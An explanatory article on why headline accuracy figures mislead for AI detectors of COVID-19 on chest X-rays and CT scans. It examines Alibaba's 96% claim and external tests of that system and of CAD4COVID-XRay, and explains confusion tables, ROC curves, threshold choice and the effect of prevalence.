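# Why headline accuracy misleads in AI detection of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans

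## What the detectors do and how their answers are counted

COVID-19 often inflames the lungs, and the inflammation can show on a chest X-ray or a CT (computed tomography) scan, which combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. From early 2020, companies and university groups built hundreds of deep-learning systems to detect the disease in these images. Deep-learning software adjusts a very large number of internal settings until its output fits a set of labelled examples, in this case images from patients with and without the disease. Developers often summarized a detector's performance in a single accuracy figure, which was often above 90%.

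In mid-February 2020 the DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced one of the first detectors, which could read a patient's CT scan in 20 seconds with 96% accuracy. DAMO had trained it on CT data from more than 5,000 cases, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba AI can read CT images in 20 seconds with 96% accuracy*, and the 96% was for telling COVID-19 apart from ordinary viral pneumonia. Sun, in *Alibaba says its AI-powered algorithm can identify coronavirus infections with 96% accuracy*, gave the figure as "up to 96%", a weaker claim. In *How DAMO Academy’s AI System Detects Coronavirus Cases*, an interview on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, DAMO's Xu Minfeng said that the team had begun training on 4 February and had a first version in under five days, and that 26 Chinese hospitals were using the system.

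Alibaba did not say in any of these accounts how many patients the 96% came from, how many of them had COVID-19, or what counted as proof that they had it. It also did not say how many of the 4% of wrong answers were missed infections and how many were false alarms. Alizila described all 5,000 cases as confirmed coronavirus cases. But when the Japanese company M3 and Alibaba Cloud won approval that June to sell the system in Japan, under the name Ali-M3, M3 (2020) put the development set at 7,038 cases, of which only 3,067 were COVID-19. *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19* (Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues, 2021) lists the rest as 1,996 cases of community-acquired pneumonia and 1,975 without pneumonia. The COVID-19 and pneumonia cases add up to 5,063, which may be where the 5,000 came from, though that is a guess.

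In Sixth Tone's *Scan-Reading AI Systems Are Helping Doctors Diagnose COVID-19*, radiologist Gong Xiangyang of Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital doubted Alibaba's 96% figure, because COVID-19 is a viral pneumonia and can look identical on CT to others, such as flu. "This 96% sounds like a PR gimmick," he said. Alibaba had not answered the outlet's questions by the time of publication. The Next Web's *Claims that AI detects coronavirus in X-rays aren’t convincing medical experts* (2020) warned that most training images for such detectors show advanced infections, which makes early ones harder to detect. In remarks reprinted by Health Imaging, Ella Kazerooni, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, said that comparing only normal with abnormal scans is "not very helpful". Her criticism does not apply to Alibaba's claim, which was about telling two kinds of pneumonia apart. That comparison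 is harder, which if anything makes 96% more surprising.

Gong's argument does not show that the figure was false, since a network might distinguish scans that look alike to a radiologist. But nobody outside the company had the means to check it. By July 2020, a research paper, *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Diagnose COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images* (2020), had repeated the figure as an established result. At about the same time, Field wrote in *How Alibaba Is Aiding In Diagnosing COVID-19 Cases* that it was unclear whether any independent party had verified Alibaba's claims.

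### Why hospitals turned to scans

The standard test for infection is RT-PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material in a nose or throat swab. It needs specialist equipment and takes at least 24 hours to give a result, according to *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, an evidence review by the international medical research network Cochrane. Test kits were also in short supply in early 2020. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis* links the uneven supply to some countries' decision to use chest imaging as a first-line test.

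China went furthest in using CT for diagnosis. *Deep Learning System to Screen Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pneumonia* (2020) recounts that doctors there called for CT to replace the laboratory test as one of the early diagnostic criteria. On 5 February, the National Health Commission added CT findings to its criteria in the fifth edition of the national guidelines. *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19* reports that the sixth edition removed them. For a short period, then, a patient could be officially diagnosed from a scan. One patient's CT has about 300 images, which take a doctor 5 to 15 minutes to read, and DAMO was offering to remove that bottleneck.

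Professional bodies elsewhere rejected CT for routine screening or diagnosis. The Health Care Blog's *CT scanning is just awful for diagnosing Covid-19* (2020) quoted the American, British and Australasian colleges of radiology to that effect. Some of the reasons were practical. As IEEE Spectrum explained that spring, a nurse can take a swab through a car window, whereas a scan exposes the patient to radiation, puts staff in an enclosed room with someone who may be infectious, and uses up protective equipment. In Radiology Business' *Experts cast further doubts on COVID chest CT*, Robert Dickson, a physician at the University of Michigan, attributed the early enthusiasm to CT having "a perceived role" before doctors had a reliable PCR test. That seems right, and it explains why the case for scanning weakened as tests arrived. By 2024 no professional medical body recommended CT for early detection,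 as Al-Momani (2024) noted in *A Literature Review on the Relative Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest CT Scans*.

X-rays are more convenient than CT scans but show less detail. An X-ray is cheap, almost every hospital can take one, and staff can bring a portable machine to the bedside. But it is a single flat picture in which the ribs, heart and lungs overlap, and it often misses early damage. CT shows the lungs slice by slice, but it needs a large dedicated scanner and produces hundreds of images to read. On CT, typical COVID-19 pneumonia appears as ground-glass opacities, which are hazy patches through which the blood vessels are still visible, and as denser areas called consolidation. These signs become more common, and more likely to affect both lungs, the longer the infection lasts.

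### From an image to an answer

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The detector that DAMO announced is a convolutional neural network, the usual deep-learning design for images. Its first layers pass small filters over the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the image matches a simple pattern, such as an edge or a speckled texture. Later layers combine those values into larger patterns, and a last step combines these into a score, normally between 0 and 1. The software learns the filters during training. It compares the score for each labelled scan with the correct label, changes the filters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

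A threshold converts a detector's score into a positive or negative result. Ali-M3 gives each scan a confidence level from 0.000 to 1.000, and its developers set the threshold at 0.5. A scan that scores 0.51 is therefore positive and one that scores 0.49 is negative, however similar the two are. A lower threshold finds more infected patients but also raises more false alarms. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of infection, because scores depend partly on the mix of scans in the training data. About 44% of Ali-M3's development cases were COVID-19, a far higher share than most clinics would see.

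Researchers measure how often a detector is right by comparing its answers with a reference standard, a test or judgement that they take as the truth. For COVID-19 this is usually RT-PCR, which is sometimes wrong itself, so a "right" answer is strictly one that agrees with the swab result. Ikenoue and colleagues tested Ali-M3 this way on 617 patients with symptoms in 11 Japanese hospitals, all of whom had received a CT scan and an RT-PCR test no more than seven days apart. The investigators who fed the scans into the software did not know the swab results. They also kept CT findings out of the reference standard, although Ali-M3's developers had included them. Including CT findings makes it easier for a detector that reads CT scans to match the standard.

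### Counting the answers

All the usual measures come from counting the patients with each combination of detector answer and reference result. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them are infected. The detector gives a positive answer for 90% of the infected patients and a negative answer for 80% of the others.

| | Infected | Not infected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive answer | 90 | 180 | 270 |
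| Negative answer | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table. The share of patients who are infected, here 100 in 1,000 or 10%, is the prevalence.

Reading down the columns gives two measures. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of infected patients who get a positive answer, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The detector misses the other 10. Specificity is the share of uninfected patients who get a negative answer, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The remaining 180 are false alarms. Their share of the uninfected, 20%, is the false-positive rate, which always equals one minus the specificity.

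Patients and doctors need to read along the rows, because they know the detector's answer and want to know whether to believe it. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of positive answers that are right. Here it is 90 of 270, or 33%, so two out of three people with a positive answer do not have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of negative answers that are right, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%. A negative answer from this detector is therefore much more reliable than a positive one.

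Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 patients who get the right answer, infected or not: 90 plus 720, which is 810, or 81%. It can also be written in terms of the other measures:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

With the numbers above, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.81, even though the detector finds nine in ten infected patients. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it lies between them, and it is close to specificity when few patients are infected.

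Two detectors with the same accuracy can also make very different errors. Among the same 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 96% means 40 wrong answers. If all 40 are infected patients whom the detector missed, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 100%. If all 40 are false alarms, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 95.6%. Alibaba's announcement is consistent with either case. A hospital that relied on the first detector would send 40 infectious people back among the others, while one that relied on the second would send none.

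Alibaba Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, later listed an accuracy of 0.96 on a product page, alongside a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.98 each. These figures cannot all come from one table like the one above, because if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.98, accuracy must also be 0.98, whatever the prevalence. Rounding cannot explain the difference. Most likely, the accuracy was for sorting scans into the three groups the company mentions (COVID-19, common pneumonia and everything else) and the other two figures were for COVID-19 against the rest, but Alibaba Cloud gave no counts that would confirm this.

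Ikenoue and colleagues did give counts. Of their 617 patients, 289 had a positive swab, and Ali-M3 classed 233 of these as positive, a sensitivity of 80.6%. It classed 224 of the other 328 as negative, a specificity of 68.3%. It was therefore right in 457 cases, an accuracy of 74%. M3's own comparison with PCR in Japan had already produced a figure below 90%, as KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI helps detect coronavirus pneumonia within a minute* reported. The developers had listed Ali-M3's accuracy as 99.0% in their datasheet, and Ikenoue and colleagues attribute the drop largely to how the developers had assembled their cases. The software in the Japanese hospitals may not have been exactly what DAMO announced in February, but the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba donates AI-enabled system to Japan to fight epidemic* (2020) described the system that went to Japan that April as the one with 96% accuracy.

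### How much of the disease a scan can show

A detector uses only the image, but some infected people have lungs that look normal, and others have damage that is hard to tell from another illness. Junichi Matsumoto, a doctor at St. Marianna University School of Medicine in Japan, told Nikkei, whose report KrASIA republished, that only about half of patients clearly show the typical signs.

The best evidence on this comes from human readers. For the fourth version of their review (May 2022), Cochrane's reviewers pooled 94 studies of people with suspected COVID-19, all of which used RT-PCR as at least part of the reference standard, and seven studies of CT in people without symptoms. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of true values compatible with the measured figure.

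| Scan and patients | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, suspected COVID-19 | 69 | 86.9% (83.6 to 89.6) | 78.3% (73.7 to 82.3) |
| X-ray, suspected COVID-19 | 17 | 73.1% (64.1 to 80.5) | 73.3% (61.9 to 82.2) |
| CT, no symptoms | 7 | 55.7% (35.4 to 74.3) | 91.1% (82.6 to 95.7) |

At the rates reported for suspected patients, people reading CT scans in the clinic with 100 infected patients among 1,000 would find 87 of the infected and raise about 195 false alarms, for an accuracy of 79%. With X-rays they would find 73 and raise about 240 false alarms, for an accuracy of 73%. The imaginary detector in the table of 1,000 patients is roughly as good as a person reading CT. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that CT is more useful for ruling COVID-19 out than for telling it apart from other respiratory illness. Alibaba said its detector made that distinction with 96% accuracy.

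These averages are rough. Individual CT studies reported sensitivities from 45% to 100% and specificities from 10% to 99%, and in just over half of all the studies the reviewers judged the risk of bias from how patients were selected to be high or unclear. Software could also exceed these averages, since a network may pick up differences too faint for the eye. But a detector that does far better than these readers needs an explanation, and the first thing to check is whether it was tested on the same kind of patients. Cochrane's reviewers included studies that recruited people suspected of having the disease and excluded those that assembled separate groups of known cases and known non-cases.

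Scans miss far more infections in people without symptoms, whether software or a person reads them. In this group, the software also raised many more false alarms than human readers. Ikenoue and colleagues ran Ali-M3 on the scans of 86 people without symptoms, 37 of whom had a positive swab. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 19 of the 37 (51%), close to the 56% that Cochrane's reviewers calculated for human readers. It also flagged 20 of the other 49, so its specificity was 59%, compared with 91% for human readers.

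## How the decision threshold trades missed cases for false alarms

Lowering Ali-M3's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would keep all its positive results and add more, some for infected patients and some for uninfected ones. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate therefore rise and fall together. Many studies reported accuracy without stating the threshold used.

### Building the ROC curve

Suppose a detector scores twelve patients, four of them infected. The table lists them from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the results when the threshold equals that patient's score, so that patient and everyone above them count as positive.

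| Threshold | This patient is | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | infected | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.83 | not infected | 25% | 12.5% | 67% |
| 0.76 | infected | 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.61 | infected | 75% | 12.5% | 83% |
| 0.54 | not infected | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.51 | not infected | 75% | 37.5% | 67% |
| 0.48 | not infected | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.46 | infected | 100% | 50% | 67% |
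| 0.33 | not infected | 100% | 62.5% | 58% |
| 0.24 | not infected | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.15 | not infected | 100% | 87.5% | 42% |
| 0.06 | not infected | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these rows as points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and no patient is classified as positive. As the threshold falls, each infected patient moves the line up by a quarter and each uninfected patient moves it right by an eighth, until every patient is classified as positive and the line reaches the top right corner. With thousands of patients, the steps become too small to see. A detector with random scores would roughly follow the diagonal, while a perfect one would go straight up and then straight across.

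The detector finds one infected patient at a threshold of 0.89, two at 0.76 and three at 0.54, but its accuracy is 75% at all three.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. In the staircase above, each uninfected patient adds a column one eighth wide, whose height is the share of infected patients who scored higher than that patient. Only one of the four infected patients outscored the uninfected patient at 0.83, so that column is 25% high. The columns for 0.54, 0.51 and 0.48 are 75% high, and the last four are 100% high. The average height of all eight columns is 81%, so the AUC is 0.81.

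That average is also the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, with a tie counting as half. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the infected patient scores higher in 26 of the 4 × 8 = 32 possible pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Only the order of the scores affects the AUC. If the software halved all twelve scores, the AUC would still be 0.81, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would no longer call anybody positive.

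### CAD4COVID-XRay in a Dutch emergency department

In *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, Murphy, Smits and colleagues (2020) measured the same AUC, 0.81, for CAD4COVID-XRay. The Dutch company Thirona built this detector by retraining its tuberculosis software on 24,678 chest X-rays, only 512 of which showed patients with COVID-19. Several of the paper's authors worked for Thirona or had financial ties to it, but the others controlled the data.

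The test images came from the emergency department of the Jeroen Bosch Hospital, which had supplied no training images. All the patients had arrived with respiratory symptoms and suspected COVID-19 between 4 March and 6 April 2020. After the researchers removed unsuitable and unreadable images, 454 patients remained, 223 with a positive RT-PCR result and 231 with a negative one. Six radiologists read the same X-rays without seeing the RT-PCR results or any clinical information. Going by the score they chose most often for each X-ray, 117 were normal, 94 showed something other than pneumonia, 26 showed pneumonia that did not look like COVID-19, and 217 looked like COVID-19.

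This test is much more realistic than sorting known COVID-19 cases from healthy volunteers. Its weakness, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledged, is that few patients had another kind of pneumonia.

They reported the detector's results at three sensitivities. The last two columns below follow from their percentages.

| Sensitivity | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Missed, of 223 | False alarms, of 231 |
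|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 61% (48 to 72) | 68% | 81% | 33 | 90 |
| 75% | 78% (66 to 83) | 77% | 76% | 56 | 51 |
| 60% | 85% (79 to 90) | 80% | 68% | 89 | 35 |

Accuracy is 73% at both the 85% and 60% settings, but the detector misses 33 infected patients at the 85% setting and 89 at the 60% setting.

Ridley (2020), in *Free AI software can help triage COVID-19 on x-ray*, a report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gave the predictive values of 68% and 81% for "an 80% sensitivity setting". The paper reports them for 85% sensitivity, which matches the arithmetic. At 80% sensitivity the detector's specificity was 69%, which gives predictive values of about 71% and 78% among these patients. A few other figures in the article also differ slightly from the published paper, so Ridley may have worked from an earlier version.

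### Why the AUC does not settle the matter

Radboudumc (2020), the lead author's hospital, announced that the detector had an AUC of 0.81 and performed comparably to all six radiologists. That is fair as an average over thresholds, but whether the detector beat one of the radiologists, reader 2, depended on the threshold. Each radiologist had scored the X-rays from 0 (normal) to 3 (consistent with COVID-19), which gives three possible cut-offs per reader, and Murphy and colleagues compared the detector with each reader at the same sensitivity. At 87% sensitivity, reader 2 had a specificity of 39% and the detector 58%. At 78% sensitivity, the reader had 69% and the detector 75%, but at 61% sensitivity, the reader had 93% and the detector 84%. A hospital that wants few missed cases should therefore prefer the detector to this radiologist, and one that wants few false alarms should prefer the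 radiologist.

That comparison is weaker than it looks at both ends. At the high-sensitivity end, the detector beat all six readers by a wide margin, but any X-ray a reader did not call entirely normal counted as positive, even if the reader had seen no sign of pneumonia, and no radiologist would diagnose COVID-19 that way. At the low-sensitivity end, four of the six readers had a higher specificity than the detector, but only reader 2's lead was statistically significant (P = 0.04), and one such result among 18 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

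Even when two AUCs are similar, the errors can differ considerably. In *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial product from the Korean company Lunit on 172 patients, 80 of them infected. The product had been trained to find lung abnormalities in general, without any COVID-19 images. Its AUC was 0.714, against an average of 0.701 for five chest radiologists. But with the threshold at 15%, its specificity was 52%, significantly lower than the radiologists' 64%. Among the radiologists, one found 56% of the infected patients and raised false alarms for 11% of the uninfected patients, while another found 65% and raised false alarms for 54%.

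A high AUC also does not identify a usable threshold, and the default of 0.5 can be useless. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) gives an example from a medical language model that also takes images. At 0.5 the model recognized none of the normal examinations (0% sensitivity and 100% specificity for "no finding"). Lowering the threshold to 0.005 gave 94.5% sensitivity and 69.6% specificity. For another category 0.5 was too low, giving 99.4% sensitivity but 10.8% specificity. Raising the threshold to 0.899 changed these to 74.0% and 81.9%.

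*Radiation-Induced Pneumonitis in the Era of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a CT detector that had to distinguish COVID-19 from lung inflammation caused by radiotherapy. With no cut-off on its risk score, the detector found 33 of 34 COVID-19 patients, but its specificity was 2%, so it also flagged nearly all the patients without the disease. A cut-off of 30% raised the specificity to 63%. The paper also reports that the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.84 with the cut-off. An ordinary AUC already covers every threshold, so the higher figure must measure something else.

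### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

CV19-Net is a chest X-ray detector trained to tell COVID-19 pneumonia from other pneumonia. *Diagnosis of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pneumonia by Using Chest Radiography* (2020) reported an AUC of 0.92 for it and gave results at two threshold settings. The high-sensitivity setting had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, while the high-specificity setting had 78% and 89%. Among 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients, each setting would give 167 right answers, an accuracy of 83.5%. Neither accuracy nor AUC can show which setting is better here, because both measures are the same for the two settings.

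What can choose is the harm that each error does. Let a missed infection cost C_miss and a false alarm C_alarm, in any common unit, such as money or expected further infections. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the sensitivity by a small amount Δs and the false-positive rate by a small amount Δf. Per patient tested, this catches prevalence × Δs more infections and adds (1 − prevalence) × Δf false alarms. The change is worth making as long as

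prevalence × Δs × C_miss > (1 − prevalence) × Δf × C_alarm

The ratio Δs/Δf is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve normally starts steep, because the highest scores belong mostly to infected patients, and flattens as the threshold falls. The best threshold is the one at which the slope has fallen to

slope = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × C_alarm / C_miss

A strict threshold makes sense when infection is rare or false alarms do a lot of harm relative to missed cases, and a lenient one makes sense in the opposite situation. Moving CV19-Net from its high-specificity setting to its high-sensitivity setting raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate by 10 points. If 20 of every 100 patients are infected, the change catches 2 more cases and causes 8 more false alarms per 100 patients, so the high-sensitivity setting is better only if a miss does more than four times the harm of a false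 alarm.

Any choice of threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states it. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy treats the two as equally bad. Another common method chooses the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. When 5% of patients are infected, that threshold is the right choice only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true on a cancer ward, but people who use this method can assume it without realising.

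The published settings of CAD4COVID-XRay allow a rough version of the calculation. The table also includes treating nobody as infected and treating everybody as infected, neither of which needs software.

| Change | Added sensitivity | Added false-positive rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nobody to the 60% setting | 60 points | 15 points | 4.0 |
| From the 60% to the 75% setting | 15 points | 7 points | 2.1 |
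| From the 75% to the 85% setting | 10 points | 17 points | 0.59 |
| From the 85% setting to everybody | 15 points | 61 points | 0.25 |

Suppose a hospital has to decide which new patients to isolate until their swab results arrive. If 20% of them are infected, there are four uninfected patients for each infected one. If putting an infectious patient on an open ward is also ten times as bad as isolating someone needlessly, the required slope is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. Moving from the 75% to the 85% setting has a slope of 0.59, so it is worthwhile, but isolating everybody is not. The hospital should therefore use the 85% setting.

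If 49% of patients are infected, as in the Dutch test set, and the relative harms of a missed case and a false alarm are unchanged, the required slope drops to 0.10. The hospital should then isolate everybody with symptoms, so the detector is of no use for this decision. Its negative predictive value at the 85% setting was 81%, so about one in five patients it cleared would take the virus onto the ward.

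Mass screening, by contrast, calls for a stricter threshold. If 1% of the people tested are infected and a missed case still counts as much as 10 false alarms, the required slope is 99 × 1/10 = 9.9, far above any in the table. Among 10,000 people, even the 60% sensitivity setting would find 60 of the 100 infected but raise 1,485 false alarms, and finding 60 people justifies only 600. A stricter threshold might still be worthwhile if the curve is steep enough near its start, but Murphy and colleagues reported no such setting.

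*Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* offers a simpler rule of thumb, which is to use a sensitive cut-off for a fast-moving or dangerous disease and a specific one where a positive result leads to a risky treatment. Unlike the formula, this rule considers only the harm from errors and leaves out prevalence. The ward and the screening programme above need opposite settings because prevalence differs between them, even though the disease and the harm from each kind of error are the same.

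### Why the threshold has to come before the test

Developers should set the threshold on tuning data, which they hold back from training and keep separate from the test images. If they choose it on the test images, they will pick the value that happens to suit those patients, and the result will look better than it would on new patients. In the table of twelve patients, a threshold of 0.61 gives the highest accuracy, 83%, only because of where a few scores happened to fall.

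Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much results are distorted when a study chooses its cut-off from its own data. They studied a depression questionnaire, but the same statistics apply to AI readings of chest scans. They pooled data from 44,503 people, drew thousands of simulated studies from the pool, and in each one chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people and 1.8 points in studies of 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value.

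With enough patients, choosing a threshold on the test images can add only a minor bias. *CARE-X* (2026), a paper on X-ray-reading software, first reported thresholds chosen on the same 1,047 images used for testing. The researchers then chose thresholds on two thirds of the images and tested them on the remaining third, in rotation. Sensitivity and specificity changed by at most 3.8 points, with the largest change for the rarest finding. They left out one task because only 38 images were positive, too few to set a stable threshold, and many early COVID-19 test sets were no larger than that.

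Murphy and colleagues also took their three settings from the test set's own curve, at sensitivities where the readers' results clustered. This is a milder problem than choosing the best point on the curve, but it still gave the detector an advantage over the radiologists, who had to commit to their readings before anyone knew the answers. The paper does not give the scores that correspond to 85%, 75% and 60% sensitivity, so a hospital that wanted the 85% setting could not look up which threshold to use.

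### Moving a threshold to another hospital

Even a threshold fixed properly in advance is specific to the hospital that supplied the tuning data. Suppose the detector in the table of twelve patients has a threshold of 0.55, which gives a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 12.5%. A second hospital has twelve similar patients, but its X-ray machine produces slightly brighter images, which raise every score by 0.1. The order of the patients is the same, so the AUC is still 0.81. But the infected patient who scored 0.46 now scores 0.56, and three more uninfected patients also score above 0.55. Sensitivity rises to 100%, but the false-positive rate rises to 50% and accuracy falls from 83% to 67%.

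When a detector is used at a new hospital, its sensitivity at a fixed threshold can change sharply in ways that its AUC doesn't reveal. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to find 14 conditions on chest X-rays from one American hospital, set the thresholds there, and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Averaged over the conditions that the hospitals shared, one network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. At Stanford, that network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it detected only one of the 121 patients who had it, although its AUC for the condition was still above 0.82. For some other conditions, sensitivity rose sharply.

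The remedy is to reset the threshold using data from local patients. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested this on software that screened emergency patients for COVID-19 in four English hospital groups, using medical records instead of scans. They had set each threshold for a sensitivity of 85%. When they moved the software unchanged to another group, the average sensitivity was as low as 67% at one site and 71% at another. Resetting the threshold raised these figures to 79% and 88%. The scores were the same, so the AUC did not change, but the extra sensitivity must have come with more false alarms.

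A change in image type can also shift the scores. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* reports a test of chest X-ray software on the flat preview images a CT scanner takes before the full scan. The threshold that had worked best in earlier tests, 0.350, gave a sensitivity of 16.6% and a specificity of 98.8%. A new threshold of 0.111 gave 61.2% and 71.7%, though the researchers chose it using the same images, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. The paper lists an accuracy of 64.1% for both thresholds, but the two figures cannot both be right for the same patients. If the first is right, the second should be about 67%. With either second figure, sensitivity nearly quadrupled while accuracy barely changed.

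Scores can also differ between groups of patients within one hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models and found that, at a shared threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly between patients of different races, although the AUC did not differ significantly between them in any model. In most models, the groups with fewer false alarms also had more missed cases, as would be expected if the groups had similar ROC curves but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each.

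Changing the threshold cannot help when the scores no longer separate infected from uninfected patients. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* (Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.60 for CAD4COVID-XRay among 3,231 people in Lesotho and South Africa, 168 of them infected, down from 0.81 in the Netherlands. Most of the infected people had mild symptoms, and a radiologist judged 100 of their 153 readable X-rays to be completely normal. The software probably worked as before, but most of the infected people's X-rays showed nothing for it to detect.

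Hospitals that buy a finished product may not be able to adjust the threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools at the manufacturers' default thresholds because the researchers could not obtain the scores and adjustable thresholds for both.

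## How accuracy changes with the share of infected patients

A detector can be 95% accurate in one clinic and 52% accurate in another just because the share of infected patients differs, even if the software, threshold and image quality are the same.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. With p for the prevalence, the formula rearranges to

accuracy = specificity + p × (sensitivity − specificity)

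Accuracy plotted against prevalence is a straight line that runs from the specificity, when nobody is infected, to the sensitivity, when everybody is. Accuracy is the same at every prevalence only if sensitivity and specificity are equal.

### Two detectors with opposite strengths

Detector A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, so it misses few infections and raises many false alarms. Detector B has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The table shows the accuracy of both detectors, and of two rules that need no detector, at three prevalences.

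| Infected | Detector A | Detector B | "No" to everyone | "Yes" to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 51.6% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 61.75% | 95.1% | 95% | 5% |

A is more accurate than B when more than 41% of patients are infected, and less accurate when fewer are.

At 5% prevalence, B is 95.1% accurate. Among 10,000 people, 500 of them infected, it classifies 9,510 correctly, only 10 more than if it had answered "no" every time, and it misses 300 of the infected people. A finds 475 of the 500, but its accuracy is only about 62% because it also raises 3,800 false alarms.

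B gets ten more answers right than saying "no" to everyone because it finds 200 infected people and raises 190 false alarms. Any detector beats "no" to everyone only if it finds more infected people than it raises false alarms, which means its positive predictive value must be above 50%. This is an odd requirement for a screening test, where a false alarm may lead only to a swab. A detector beats "yes" to everyone only if its negative predictive value is above 50%, and B does not meet this condition at 80% prevalence.

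An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the accuracy the better of these two rules would have reached on the same patients.

### What a positive answer is worth

Predictive values also depend on prevalence, and more steeply. The share of positive answers that are right is

positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

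A positive answer multiplies the odds of infection by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is called the positive likelihood ratio. This ratio is about 2.4 for A (0.95/0.40) and 20 for B (0.40/0.02). At 5% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 19. A positive answer from A raises them to 1 to 8, an 11% chance of infection, while one from B raises them to 20 to 19, a 51% chance.

| Infected | A: positive answers right | A: negative answers right | B: positive answers right | B: negative answers right |
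|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 99.9% | 17% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 11% | 99.6% | 51% | 97% |
| 20% | 37% | 98% | 83% | 87% |
| 50% | 70% | 92% | 95% | 62% |
| 80% | 90% | 75% | 99% | 29% |

When infection is rare, positive predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Even if A found every infected person, its positive predictive value at 5% prevalence would rise only from 11.1% to 11.6%.

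A high negative predictive value is less informative when prevalence is low, because most patients are uninfected to begin with. At 5% prevalence, 97% of the patients B calls negative are uninfected, compared with 95% of all patients.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, reported on the Lunit software that a Seoul hospital used in early 2020 for patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. Of 332 patients with a swab result, 16 were infected, a prevalence of 4.8%. Radiologists who could see the software's output found 11 of the 16 but raised 105 false alarms, so 9.5% of their positive reports were right. Their accuracy works out at 67%, while calling every patient uninfected would have been 95% accurate.

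The software alone found 7 of the 16 infected patients and raised 127 false alarms. A patient it flagged had a 5.2% chance of infection, compared with 4.8% for the group as a whole. The sensitivity is very uncertain with only 16 infected patients, but the hospital would have learned almost nothing about who had COVID-19 from the software by itself.

The same product at the same 15% threshold had a much higher positive predictive value in the later study by Hwang and colleagues, where 80 of 172 patients were infected. Of its 101 positive results, 57 (56%) were correct. Part of the improvement came from higher sensitivity (71% against 44%), but most came from the higher prevalence. With the later study's sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be only 7% at a prevalence of 4.8%.

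### High sensitivity beside low accuracy

Several published detectors resemble A, including CAD4COVID-XRay at its 85% sensitivity setting. *Comparing a deep learning model's diagnostic performance to that of radiologists* reports a test of another, Svita_DL8, on 430 chest X-rays, 177 of them from infected patients. The developers chose thresholds to maximize sensitivity, and the detector flagged 162 of the 177 (91.5%). It also flagged 113 of the 253 X-rays from uninfected patients, which lowered its specificity to 55.3% and its accuracy to 70.2%.

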